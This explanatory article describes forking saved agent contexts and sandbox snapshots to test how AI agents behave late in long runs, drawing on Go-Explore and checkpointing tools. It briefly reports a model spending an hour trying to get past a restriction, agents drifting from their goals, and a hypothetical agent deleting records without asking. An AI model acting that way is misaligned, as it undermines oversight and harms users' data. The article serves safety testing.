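# Forking saved agent and environment snapshots to run many test continuations

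## What does it mean to fork a test run from a saved state?

Forking is a method of testing AI agents, programs in which a language model works on a task by itself over many steps. A tester lets an agent work until it reaches a situation worth studying, saves the state of the whole run, and then starts many separate continuations from the saved copy. The name comes from the Unix function fork(), which a running program calls to create a copy of itself that runs separately. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison for agents in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*. Much of the published work uses forking to help agents succeed more often, by going back to a good moment in a failed attempt and trying again. Testers instead use it to learn how often an agent does something, such as ignoring an instruction, in a situation that comes up only hours into a job.

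### Agents, turns and the two parts of the state

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, usually called the harness, carries out its requests to use tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. At a workshop in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

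The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents, gives a small example of the loop. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns three failures. The model then requests and receives the contents of two files. It edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes a short report without requesting a tool, which ends the loop. This example has four turns, where a turn is one message from the model together with its tool calls and their results. The whole sequence, from the first instruction to the end, is a run. Larger tasks take dozens or hundreds of tool calls.

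A model writes each message using only its context, which contains the instructions, the tool descriptions, its own earlier messages and every tool result. It has no other memory of the run. The context grows with each turn, and developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When the context nears its maximum size, many harnesses compact it by replacing older messages with a summary, which can leave out an instruction from early in the run.

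Tool calls take effect in the sandbox, an isolated computer (a container or a virtual machine) where the harness executes the agent's commands. The sandbox holds the files, installed packages, databases and any programs the agent has left running. The model receives information about the sandbox only through the results of its calls, so the transcript may not match the sandbox's state. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, while the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

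Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, a system that lets coding agents branch off from earlier points of their own attempts, write this down compactly. After *t* completed turns the state of a run is a pair, s = (e, h), where e is the environment (the sandbox) and h is the history (the context). One turn then goes as follows, with a for the model's message and o for the results that come back:

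```
a_t              ~  π( · | h_t )
(e_t+1, o_t+1)   ~  P( · | e_t, a_t )
h_t+1            =  Update( h_t, a_t, o_t+1 )
```

In the first line, the model π samples a message from a probability distribution that depends only on the context. In the second, the sandbox executes the calls in that message, which changes the sandbox and produces results. In the third, the harness adds the message and results to the context, compacting it if necessary. The "~" sign means a random draw, so two continuations from the same pair (e, h) can differ as early as the next message, which is why it makes sense to run more than one.

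The notation also shows why a run can be forked only between turns. A single message may contain several tool calls, and the model sees none of their results until all have finished. Partway through those calls, the sandbox has already changed, but there is no matching context from which the model could continue.

How much a tester has to save depends on the agent. For one that only converses, as Xu and colleagues point out, the conversation log is the whole state, and saving it is nearly trivial. An agent that works on a computer also needs its files saved, and sometimes the memory of running programs. The conversation and the computer's state can't replace each other. *FOCUS* (2026), a work on training agents for long tasks, restores context and workspace together whenever it samples a new continuation. It also uses compaction, which rewrites the context but leaves the workspace unchanged,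 so neither can be reconstructed from the other afterwards. In *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the stored state includes the agent's remaining tool calls and tokens, and the state of the random-number generators behind the environment and the simulated user. These smaller items matter too. For example, a run that has nearly used up its tool calls or tokens can end quite differently from one with plenty left.

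### Why testers want states from late in a run

The most obvious reason to test long runs is that some failures appear only in them. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). During limited internal use the model did things that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. In one case the model spent an hour trying to get past a restriction where earlier models had given up. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, a weakness that a test of five or ten turns is unlikely to expose.

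Two other papers offer similar but narrow evidence. On *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per user request late in a session than early on. Part of that drop may be harmless, since an agent that has already loaded and cleaned its data has less left to do. The benchmark's creators suspect that agents also check their work less, which makes early mistakes harder to catch. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well on static, single-turn benchmarks, but many agents were still vulnerable to being pulled off their goals by pressure from their accumulated context. It recommends that developers simulate long tasks before deployment.

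Running the agent from the start and waiting is a poor way to reach such states. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* evaluates agents with long contexts, and most of its full runs spent little time near the context limit, so it tests continuations of long histories separately. Even then, some runs are unusable because they finish too early or their context jumps past the chosen range in a single turn.

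Starting every test run from the beginning also takes a lot of time and tokens. According to Liu and colleagues, a single attempt at a long programming task can take hours, during which the agent reads an unfamiliar codebase, installs packages, builds the software and runs its tests. They measured this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks. One attempt per task by the model Kimi K3 took about 13,000 tool calls and 1.15 billion tokens, or about 115 calls and 10 million tokens per task. Presumably most of those tokens are context that the model rereads at each step. Four attempts per task took 4.6 billion tokens, because each fresh attempt repeats the exploration and setup. A tester who only wants to study ten turns near the end of such a run has to rerun all the earlier turns each time.

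Paying for a second run also does not guarantee the same situation. The model's messages vary, so it may solve the problem by another route and never reach the point in question. OpenAI met a related difficulty when it replayed some internal cases in which its model had misbehaved, to test new safeguards. It warns that the replays may not repeat the original behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because it could rebuild the environments only imperfectly.

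### What counts as a fork

A snapshot is a stored copy of the sandbox at one moment. A saved state combines a snapshot with the prefix, which is everything in the model's context up to that moment. To fork is to start one or more separate runs from a saved state, and what the agent does in each run after that point is a continuation, or branch. In Liu and colleagues' system, each continuation gets the matching context and a fresh sandbox restored to the saved condition. The new run consists of the old turns followed by the new ones, without executing the old turns again. Each continuation also writes to its own copy of the disk, so one branch can delete a file without deleting it from the others. These copies need few extra resources because they share any data that none of them has changed.

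Restarting from the beginning also restores a saved copy, but of the untouched starting point. Xu and colleagues describe this as the standard practice of agent benchmarks, where the harness resets to a clean state, lets the agent act until it succeeds or fails, and repeats this *k* times. Restarts estimate P(B | s₀), the probability that some behaviour B occurs over the task as a whole, while forks estimate P(B | s_t), the probability that it occurs given that the run has reached state s_t. A tester can therefore use forks to measure how often the agent misbehaves once it is in that state, but not how often it gets there.

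Crash recovery uses much the same mechanism as forking. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save a long test at intervals, by default every 500,000 tokens, and resume it if the machine fails. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the agent's messages and other registered state, chosen sandbox directories, and the record of events. It saves only between turns, for the reason given above. But crash recovery aims to finish one run as if nothing had happened, so each crash leads to one resumption, and by default Inspect deletes its checkpoints once the evaluation completes. A tester who forks keeps the saved state and starts new runs from it as often as the budget allows.

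A "fork" may copy only part of a run's state. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, resuming a session adds to the existing conversation, while forking one creates a new session with a copy of the conversation and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic warns that forking does not copy the files. Two forks working in the same directory would see and overwrite each other's edits, and one might find that a file it had just read was gone. The system in *Returning to Development States* (2026) does the reverse. It restores the complete sandbox of a failed coding attempt but starts the model with an empty context, so that it can take a new approach to the half-finished work. This is sensible for finishing the work but would be useless for testing how an agent behaves after five hours, because the model's memory of those hours is in its context.

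Some testers write a history for the model instead of running the agent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) does this to examine why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. It writes the same decision point into a transcript in several ways: with the attempt missing, with the error message a standard harness would return, with an invented success, or with a neutral reply. It then measures the probability the model assigns to one fixed next action in each version. This takes very little compute and cleanly isolates one cause, which a natural run rarely does. However, no sandbox contains the results of the invented success, so if the agent were free to continue, its next look at the files could contradict its history. A history written by someone else may also differ from any the model would have produced itself.

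A fork can provide some of that control. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes tests of agents that talk with a simulated user. The software saves the state before each user message, then reloads a saved state, substitutes a different user reply, and lets the agent continue. Everything before the substituted reply happened in the original run, and two branches from the same saved state differ at their start only in that reply.

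### An example in figures

Suppose a company wants to test an agent before letting it move a billing system to a new database. Its instructions forbid deleting old records without asking. Several hours into the test, the disk fills up, and deleting the records would be the quickest way to free space. The tester wants to know how often the agent deletes them without asking.

The following figures are illustrative and come from no price list:

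| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of one run from the start to the moment when the disk is full | $40 |
| Cost of one continuation of ten turns from there | about $2 |
| Context at the fork | 200,000 tokens |
| The tester's whole budget | $1,000 |

Ten turns are enough to see whether the agent deletes the records, stops to ask, or finds another way to free up space. Forking cuts the cost from $40 to $2, but it has two drawbacks. All continuations from one saved state share the same past, so their outcomes are correlated, and the tester learns less about the agent in general from a hundred of them than from a hundred independent runs. A few saved states also cover only a few of the situations the agent could face. Others, such as a disk that fills up during the backup or a colleague's message that seems to permit the deletion, stay untested however many continuations the tester runs.

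## Where does the idea of returning to a state before exploring come from?

The clearest statement of the idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm of the same name that stores the situations it has reached, returns to one of them, and only then tries something new. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, extended the method. Restarting from saved points is older than either paper, but these two explain why it helps and measure the resources it requires.

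The main test cases were two Atari games in which rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may have to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many moves lose a few points, so earlier programs learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

### Detachment and derailment

The usual remedy for rare rewards was intrinsic motivation, an extra reward for reaching places the program has seldom visited. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this approach fails because of what they call detachment and derailment.

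Detachment means losing track of a promising place. For example, a program might start between two mazes, explore half of the west maze, then wander by chance into the east maze and explore all of it. By then it has used up the bonus along the path into the west maze, and training on the east maze may have overwritten what it learned about the west, so nothing leads it back to the unexplored half.

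Derailment happens when a program's random exploration stops it from getting back to a place it has already found. Most programs explore by mixing random actions into a policy, the function (often a neural network) that picks an action in each state. Suppose a place is 500 exact moves from the start and the program makes a random move 1% of the time. If any random move ruins the attempt, the program reaches the place in about 0.7% of attempts (0.99 to the power 500). Making fewer random moves would get it there more often, but it would then explore very little after arriving.

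These are hypotheses about why earlier programs failed, and the group's direct evidence mostly concerns derailment. In the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 runs of an intrinsic-motivation program that had to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. In all 20 runs the program discovered how to close the gripper around the object, but in 18 of them it did so at most a tenth as often as it touched the object, even though the grasp earned a larger bonus. The program had found the grasp but couldn't reliably return to it.

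### The archive, the cells and the loop

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited. A game has too many states to store them all, so the algorithm groups similar states into cells and keeps one state per cell. The 2019 version shrank each game frame to an image of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few shades of grey, and frames that produced the same image fell into the same cell.

The archive begins with the starting state alone. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

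1. It chooses a cell at random, with higher probability for cells it has seldom visited. In the *Nature* experiments the weight was W = 1/√(C + 1), where C counts the exploration steps that have passed through the cell. A cell with C = 3 has weight 0.5 and a cell with C = 99 has weight 0.1, so the algorithm picks the first five times as often.
2. It returns to the state stored for that cell, without any exploratory moves on the way.
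3. It explores from there with 100 random actions. Each action repeats the previous one with 95% probability, which makes the character move in a consistent direction instead of jittering on the spot.
4. It updates the archive. A state in a new cell goes in, together with its score and the list of actions that led to it. If the cell is already there, the new state replaces the old one only when it has a higher score, or the same score after fewer actions.

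This loop uses no neural network. It explores only by taking random actions, so any success must come from the archive and from returning to earlier states.

How one defines a cell matters a great deal. With the same 11-by-8 images that worked on Montezuma's Revenge, the 2019 version reached about 22 rooms of Pitfall and found no reward. The group suspected that too many different situations had landed in the same cell. Finer shades of grey took some runs to 30 rooms before they exhausted the machine's 50 GB of memory. For the *Nature* paper the group therefore let the software adjust the image size and the number of shades during the run. It tries out different settings on a sample of recent frames and keeps those with the highest value of

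```
O = H / L
H = − Σ p_i log(p_i) / log(n)
L = √( |n/T − 1| + 1 )
```

where n is the number of cells that the settings produce, T is a target number, and p_i is the share of frames that fall in cell i. H reaches its maximum of 1 when the frames spread evenly over the cells. L has its minimum of 1 when n equals T, and grows as n moves away from it. The formula thus penalises settings that lump nearly everything together as well as settings that give almost every frame its own cell.

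People who know the game can also define the cells by hand, for example by the character's position, the room number and the keys it holds. The rule for choosing among cells can also be improved. In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) changed only this rule, adding a bonus for cells that border an enclosed region the program has walked around but not entered. His version found the goal in 167 of 189 small test worlds, against 152 for plain Go-Explore. The worlds come from his own benchmark, which he built around such enclosed shapes.

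### Robustification

The exploration loop produces a list of actions. An Atari emulator behaves identically each time, so replaying the list works. A slight change, such as an enemy arriving a moment later, can make the list fail. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, robustification, which trains a neural network to reach the same result under varying conditions.

The group used the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen published in 2018. Training starts close to the end of the recorded solution, where the network needs only a few good moves to match the recording's score. Each time the network does so reliably, the starting point moves a little earlier, until the network can play from the beginning. During this phase the group disturbed the game with up to 30 idle steps at the start and a 25% chance at each step that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the chosen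 one (known as sticky actions). The network may depart from the recording because training rewards only the score.

Robustification did not always work. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, only 40% of attempts succeeded when the network learned from a single recorded solution, while all five succeeded when it could learn from ten. On Pitfall, all five attempts with full-length solutions failed, and the group had to cut the solutions to at most half their length. One likely reason is that Pitfall has rooms that look nearly identical but require opposite moves, and the backward algorithm restores the emulator's state in the middle of a game without giving the network the history of earlier rooms. The same problem arises in forking when a tester restores an agent's sandbox but gives the model an empty context.

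### Three ways of returning

Go-Explore can return to a state by restoring the simulator, by replaying the stored actions, or by following a learned policy.

Restoring means saving the emulator's complete internal state and loading it again later. It uses no game frames, however deep in the game the state is. The resulting solutions are fixed lists of actions, so they need robustification afterwards. On Montezuma's Revenge without hand-made cells, the 2019 version's successful runs took an average of 10.8 hours to solve the first level on one 22-processor machine. Robustification then took 2.4 days on 16 graphics processors.

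Replaying means starting a new game and executing the stored actions in order. This needs no snapshot, only an environment that responds the same way every time. But each return costs the full length of the path. The group saved states instead, and calculated how many frames replaying would have needed. These are the averages for Montezuma's Revenge with hand-made cells:

| Level solved | Frames with restoring | Frames with replaying | Ratio |
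| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 million | 1.5 billion | about 26 |
| 3 | 173 million | 12 billion | about 69 |
| 5 | 305 million | 38 billion | about 125 |
| 7 | 432 million | 75 billion | about 174 |

The ratio grows because later states take longer paths to reach. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose interesting moments come hours into a run.

Following a learned policy means training a neural network to travel to a given cell. The group's network did poorly when they gave it a distant cell directly, so they gave it the cells along the best known path one at a time, with a reward for reaching each. The network has to execute every step of each return in the environment, and training it takes computation throughout. But it learns to handle randomness from the start, so it needs no separate robustification phase, and the policy can also be used to explore. In the preprint of the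 *Nature* paper, exploring with the policy discovered over four times as many cells as exploring with random actions.

The two variants' scores roughly indicate how much performance the group lost by giving up snapshots. With hand-made cells, the restoring variant averaged over 1.7 million points on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 on Pitfall after robustification, while the policy-based variant reached 97,728 and 20,093. The comparison isn't quite fair, since on Montezuma's Revenge the restoring variant used about 20 billion frames (ten exploration runs of one billion each, plus ten billion for robustification) against 12 billion, and the policy-based scores were still rising at the end. Even so, the gap of nearly eighteen times on that game is large.

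### What the method achieved

The main *Nature* results use cells made from shrunken frames, with no knowledge of the particular game. The scores are averages:

| Score | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Earlier best program | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore after exploration | 24,758 | 6,945 |
| Go-Explore after robustification | 43,791 | 6,954 |

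Go-Explore's result is much stronger on Montezuma's Revenge, where its trained networks scored almost four times the previous best, than on Pitfall, where they only just passed the average human. The previous best of zero on Pitfall also depends on the rules of comparison, since Ecoffet and colleagues counted only earlier programs tested with sticky actions. Agent57, which DeepMind published at about the same time, scored 18,756 on Pitfall under the easier conditions without sticky actions. Go-Explore processed about 30 billion frames, which is similar to other large systems of the time but far more than many older programs.

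The robot arm provides a cleaner comparison. In simulation, it had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm, earned no reward in a billion frames. The intrinsic-motivation program also earned none in two billion, although it had the same hand-made cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore's exploration phase found solutions for all four shelves within 20 million frames. The often-quoted success rate of 99% refers to robustification. According to the preprint, 198 of 200 training runs ended with a network that placed the object reliably, defined as a success rate above 98.5% sustained over 150 rounds of training. The other two had not succeeded after three billion frames.

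### The objection about the real world

The first announcement of Go-Explore, in 2018, started a debate about whether a learning program should be allowed to reset its simulator to an earlier state, since this is impossible in the real world. A robot that drops a glass, for example, can't undo the drop.

Ecoffet and colleagues replied that the objection treats two kinds of problem as one. Some problems have no simulator, so a program must cope with randomness while it learns, but in many others only the finished program has to. Roboticists already train in simulation because learning on a physical robot is slow and can damage it, and the group saw no principled reason not to use a simulator's ability to save and load. Robustification with random disturbances then makes the program reliable. For problems without a simulator, they proposed the policy-based variant, which the *Nature* paper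 shows works on both games. Both approaches are still in use. Carlson restores snapshots on Montezuma's Revenge, while his explorer for simulated homes walks to every place it chooses.

The reply does not resolve a problem that the group itself raised, the busy highway. A robot has to cross a road with heavy, unpredictable traffic, and there is a bridge some way off. No robot could cross through the traffic reliably, but Go-Explore saves its progress after each lucky step, so it will eventually reach the other side that way. Because this path is shorter, it replaces the one over the bridge, and robustification then tries to teach a crossing that can't be done reliably. The group suggested robustifying from many solutions, including some that use the bridge, or repeating the exploration with different random seeds to see which solutions hold up. The policy-based variant should avoid the problem,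 since it has to make the crossing again on every return. The group had not tested any of these remedies on such a problem, and said that the Atari games had not required it.

### Earlier uses of saved states

Ecoffet and colleagues list several earlier methods with related ideas. Storing known states and exploring outward from them goes back at least to E³, an algorithm Kearns and Singh published in 2002 that is practical only for small problems. MAP-Elites (2015) keeps an archive sorted into bins by behaviour rather than by place. Planning programs had also long searched inside the Atari emulator. Fractal Monte Carlo, for instance, runs a fixed number of copies of the game and occasionally replaces the less successful ones with clones of the better ones, which is a form of forking. It scored 5,600 on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues think it did not score higher partly because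 it restarts the search after every move and keeps no lasting record of where it has been.

Two other precursors come closer to testing. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a learning algorithm from 2015, has a sampling scheme called "vine" that restarts a simulator from intermediate states and tries several actions from each one. It does this to estimate how good those actions are, whereas Go-Explore returns to states to explore further from them. In software security, fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Snapshot-based fuzzers load a saved copy of the program for each new input instead of starting the program again.

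### What carries over to testing agents

Much of this applies directly to testing language-model agents. A tester's collection of saved states is an archive, and testers have the same choices for returning to a state. They can restore the sandbox and the prefix, or replay the recorded tool calls in a fresh sandbox, which saves the model's computation but not the running time of the commands. They can also have the agent do the whole job again, which resembles returning with a policy, except that nobody has trained the agent to reach that particular situation. The objection about the real world applies less to testers, because they can copy the sandbox, although they can't copy an outside service that the agent has contacted.

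Go-Explore's aim is harder to transfer to testing, because it looks for any path to success, including lucky ones, while a tester often wants to know how likely the model is to do something. Suppose the highway has five lanes and a pedestrian has a one-in-ten chance of getting across each. From the kerb, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. With a saved state after every lane, the search needs about 50 attempts on average. From those attempts alone, a tester would learn that a crossing is possible but not how rare it is. A tester who recorded the one-in-ten rate at each lane could multiply the five rates to estimate the chance of crossing, provided that the saved states were typical of those a pedestrian reaches. Go-Explore's are not typical, because it keeps the best state it has found for each cell.

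Random actions don't work for testing a model's behaviour either. They can find new rooms with little compute, but a random sequence of tool calls doesn't show what the model would choose, so the model itself has to generate every continuation.

Go-Explore suits testers who want to find out whether a failure is possible at all. Koren and Kochenderfer used it to stress-test simulated vehicles, and others have used it to red-team language-model agents, that is, to attack them on purpose to find weaknesses. The algorithm also turned up a fault in the Atari experiments, though nobody was looking for one. Of the 57 runs in 2019 that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, 51 got their highest score from a little-known bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested using the search to find simulated catastrophes, to give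 robots examples of what to avoid.

Robustification also has a counterpart in testing, which is to check that a failure found from a saved state also occurs in runs from the start. The tester must not train the model while doing this, since that would change the thing under test. Suppose the billing agent from the earlier example deletes the old records in 30 of 100 continuations from a snapshot where the disk is full. If the disk fills up in only one fresh run in twenty, the deletion happens in about 1.5% of fresh runs. At $40 each, the $1,000 budget pays for 25 fresh runs, and the chance that none of them contains a deletion is about 69%. Finding no deletions would therefore be weak evidence that the fork had produced a false alarm. It would be more useful to measure how often the disk fills up in the fresh runs.

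## What must be saved of the sandbox for a fork to be faithful?

An Atari emulator keeps a game's whole state in one place, so Go-Explore could save and restore it exactly. An agent's sandbox is a complete computer, whose state includes the contents of its disk, the memory of running programs and connections to other machines. A snapshot that omits one of these may still look usable, because the agent can continue from it. But the agent may then act differently than it would have in the original run, and the tester can't tell whether the model or the incomplete snapshot caused the difference.

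A fork is faithful if continuations from the restored state have the same probability distribution as continuations from the original state. The restored sandbox and context, the pair (e, h) from the first section, must match the originals in everything that could affect a later message or tool result. Other differences, such as a missing temporary file that no program will open again, are harmless.

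### The layers of a sandbox

In the billing example, at the moment when the disk fills up, the state would include:

- files, such as the agent's migration scripts, its logs, and the old records that take up the space;
- installed packages, such as a database client (these are files too, but they usually sit in system directories, so a copy of the agent's working directory misses them);
- running programs and their memory, such as the database server and a copying job in the background;
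- the shell session, meaning the current directory, the variables the agent has set and any environment it has activated;
- open connections, for example between the migration script and the database server;
- remote services, such as a customer database on another company's machines.

The shell session is easy to overlook. DAPLab, a Columbia University research lab that builds systems for branching agent environments, says it underestimated the session's importance at first. An interactive shell depends on a terminal device, so saving the shell program alone isn't enough. Most sandboxes avoid this problem by running each command in a new terminal, but then a variable the agent sets in one command is gone by the next.

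The layers also depend on one another. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a system restores only one of them. If it restores the files but leaves a program running, the program's memory still holds the contents of files that no longer exist. If it restores only the program, the program works on files that have changed since the snapshot.

### When the context and the sandbox come from different moments

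The same thing can happen between the sandbox and the conversation. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, present a system for saving and restoring agent sandboxes, and give a small example of the problem. The agent runs two commands that write to a file called foo:

```
an early turn:   echo "a" > foo      foo now contains  ab without the b:  a
turn 3:          echo "b" >> foo     foo now contains  ab
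```

Some agents run inside their own sandbox, so the conversation is held in the memory of a program there. Suppose a system saved the files after turn 3 but last saved that program's memory after turn 2. After a restore, the file contains "ab" but the agent's context ends at turn 2, so the agent appends "b" again and the file becomes "abb". Both commands succeed without an error message. In the billing example, the same mismatch could copy a batch of invoices into the new database twice, and a tester reading the transcript might well blame the model.

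Crab prevents this by logging every request to the model and its response. When the restored agent repeats an old request, Crab answers from the log, without executing the old commands again, until the agent's memory matches the files.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often incomplete recovery ruins a run. They took 50 tasks that an agent had already solved from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They crashed each run once at a random point and recovered it in different ways, once with the model's recorded messages and once with a live model:

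| What they recovered | Solved with recorded messages | Solved with a live model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing (restart from the beginning) | 100% | 100% |

When only the conversation was restored, the live model did better than the recording, presumably because it could redo some of the lost work. When the files were restored too, it did worse. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent may notice something missing and try to repair it, which makes the run differ more from the original. Such repairs are a problem for a tester even when the task succeeds. If the database server is missing from the billing sandbox, the agent may spend its ten turns restarting the server and never get to the question of the old records.

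How much a tester has to save depends on the work. In a larger evaluation, with 100 tasks for each agent, recovering the conversation and files was enough in 28% and 42% of runs for two agents on Terminal-Bench. It was enough in every run on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in software projects and seldom leave programs running. A tester whose agent only edits code may therefore need to save only the sandbox's files. But this evaluation used only recorded messages, so it tested whether the final result survived, not whether a live model would have behaved the same way after the restore.

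A comparison by DAPLab suggests that saving more of the sandbox can give worse results if the snapshot is still incomplete. It ran the same search algorithm on Terminal-Bench with several ways of saving the sandbox. Saving only files did about as well as running the agent 20 times from the beginning and keeping the best attempt, which solved under 30% of tasks in more than two hours. Saving files and program memory, but not the terminal session, did worse. DAPLab attributes this to both slower checkpoints and the missing session, but did not measure the two effects separately. Its own system, Waypoint, also saves the session and solved the same share of tasks in under ten minutes.

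### Saving files, programs or a whole machine

The most familiar mechanism is the container commit, in which software such as Docker turns a container's current files into a new image that a tester can use to start any number of containers. A commit keeps edited files, installed packages and configuration, but drops the shell session, background jobs, running services and connections. Dong and colleagues put the commit time at 50 milliseconds to 10 seconds, depending on how much data has changed, and the restart time at 1 to 10 seconds.

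A tester can recover the lost programs by rerunning the earlier commands, but this is slow. Dong and colleagues measured a setup that copies the files, restarts the agent and then repeats its actions. Each restore took 14.2 seconds, and copying the files took only 4% of that time.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that freezes a program and all the programs it has started, then writes their memory, threads, process numbers and open files to disk so that it can recreate them later. It does not copy the sandbox's files, so Crab pairs it with ZFS, a file system that can take snapshots of its own state. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a ZFS snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds, whereas 16 simultaneous CRIU dumps of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds and 64 dumps of 1 GB each took 47 seconds, even on fast local disks. Restoring requires elevated system permissions, and each restored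 copy gets its own memory, so a hundred continuations of a 1 GB program could need 100 GB.

CRIU can save time by writing only the memory that has changed since its previous dump. Linux marks each page of memory (a 4 KB block) when a program writes to it, and CRIU reads these marks. But a restore leaves every page marked, so the next dump has to be complete, which slows down a tester who wants to fork again from a continuation. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) clears the marks just before the restored programs resume. It also adjusts the dump's recorded creation time, which CRIU checks to make sure the dump belongs to the same program. For a program with 8 GB of memory, this made the next dump 11 times faster than with CRIU's own method.

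A snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, saves more at once. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can write a machine's whole memory to disk. That includes the shell session, the background jobs and the operating system's own records, so the tester doesn't have to work out which programs matter. The tester does have to copy the virtual disk separately, at the same moment. Dong and colleagues put saving at 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds and restoring at 120 to 700 milliseconds. DAPLab considers virtual machines too heavy for agents that branch every few steps. The overhead is easier to accept for a tester who saves a state once and restores it a hundred times.

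Published comparisons sometimes disagree about what a product saves. Wu and colleagues list E2B, a commercial sandbox service based on Firecracker, as saving the full virtual machine. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes E2B's snapshots as covering files but not the memory of running programs. A tester can find out by starting a counter in the background, taking a snapshot, restoring it, and checking whether the counter has kept its value and is still running.

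### Copying only what changes

Copy-on-write avoids most of the copying. All the forks read the same data, and a fork gets its own copy of a piece only when it changes that piece.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, apply this to files with BranchFS, a file system that runs without administrator rights. Each branch starts with an empty folder for its changes. When an agent first edits a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into that folder, and the branch uses that copy from then on. For every other file, it looks in the parent branch, then the parent's parent, and finally the original directory. A deleted file leaves a marker so that the original does not reappear. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds in a directory of 100 files and 310 microseconds in one of 10,000.

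BranchFS is designed to keep the one branch that works. When one branch commits its changes to the parent, the others become invalid. A tester who wants results from every branch can avoid this by never committing, since discarding a branch leaves its siblings intact. A greater worry is that a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) can lead from a branch to a file outside it that all branches share, so one continuation could alter what another reads. BranchFS also doesn't save running programs. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call, branch(), that would copy memory too, but they have not built it.

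DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, applies the same principle to files and memory together. They found that one step of an agent searching for a bug fix changed on average about 12% of its program memory and 0.005% of its files. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the layer that currently receives changes and puts an empty one on top. To save the program, it copies it with the Unix fork() call and keeps the copy frozen as a template, while CRIU writes a second version to disk in the background. To restore, it switches the files back before starting a new program from the template, so the program never reads files from the wrong moment.

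DeltaBox takes a checkpoint in 10.83 milliseconds, entirely while the agent waits for the model, and restores one in 1.86 milliseconds on average. If it has discarded the template because memory ran short, it restores from disk in 9.29 milliseconds. It can also start up to 64 copies from one template at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, which is close to what a tester needs to run many continuations from one saved state. But DeltaBox requires a modified part of the Linux kernel, which many shared computing centres would not allow.

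TimeTravelContainer, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues built at NVIDIA, avoids this requirement. It extends gVisor, which imitates the Linux kernel and handles the requests that sandboxed programs would otherwise make to the real one. Since gVisor keeps track of every process, file and internal network connection, TimeTravelContainer can copy a whole running container without special permissions. At the fork it marks every memory page as shared, then gives a branch a private copy of a page when that branch first writes to it.

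The NVIDIA group tested this on very large chip-design programs. The usual way to duplicate a session of Innovus, a commercial layout tool, is to save the design and load it into a new instance of the program. On a design of about 119,000 cells, this took 86.5 seconds, including 75.1 for loading, while forking the running container took 1.03 seconds. On a design of about 719,000 cells, forking cut the time from 185.7 seconds to 3.01. After six copies of the smaller design had each made edits, they used 12.2 GB of memory instead of 27.9. The 84-fold speedup on the smaller design is relative to the tool's own saving and loading, and the group did not time CRIU or Firecracker on the same task.

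The following table compares the mechanisms. The times come from different machines and workloads, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Mechanism | What it saves | What it misses | Time | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docker commit | Files and packages | Programs, memory, shell session | 50 ms–10 s to save, 1–10 s to restart | Docker |
| CRIU | Running programs and their memory | Files | 0.7–1.0 s in most of Crab's process dumps, far longer under load | Elevated permissions, plus a file snapshot |
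| Firecracker snapshot | The whole memory of a virtual machine | The virtual disk | 200 ms–2 s to save, 120–700 ms to restore | Hardware support for virtual machines |
| BranchFS | Files in the workspace | Programs and memory | Under 0.35 ms to branch | No administrator rights |
| DeltaBox | Files and programs | Remote services | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore | A modified kernel component |
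| TimeTravelContainer | Files, programs, internal connections | Remote services | 1.03–3.01 s to fork a large program | gVisor, no administrator rights |

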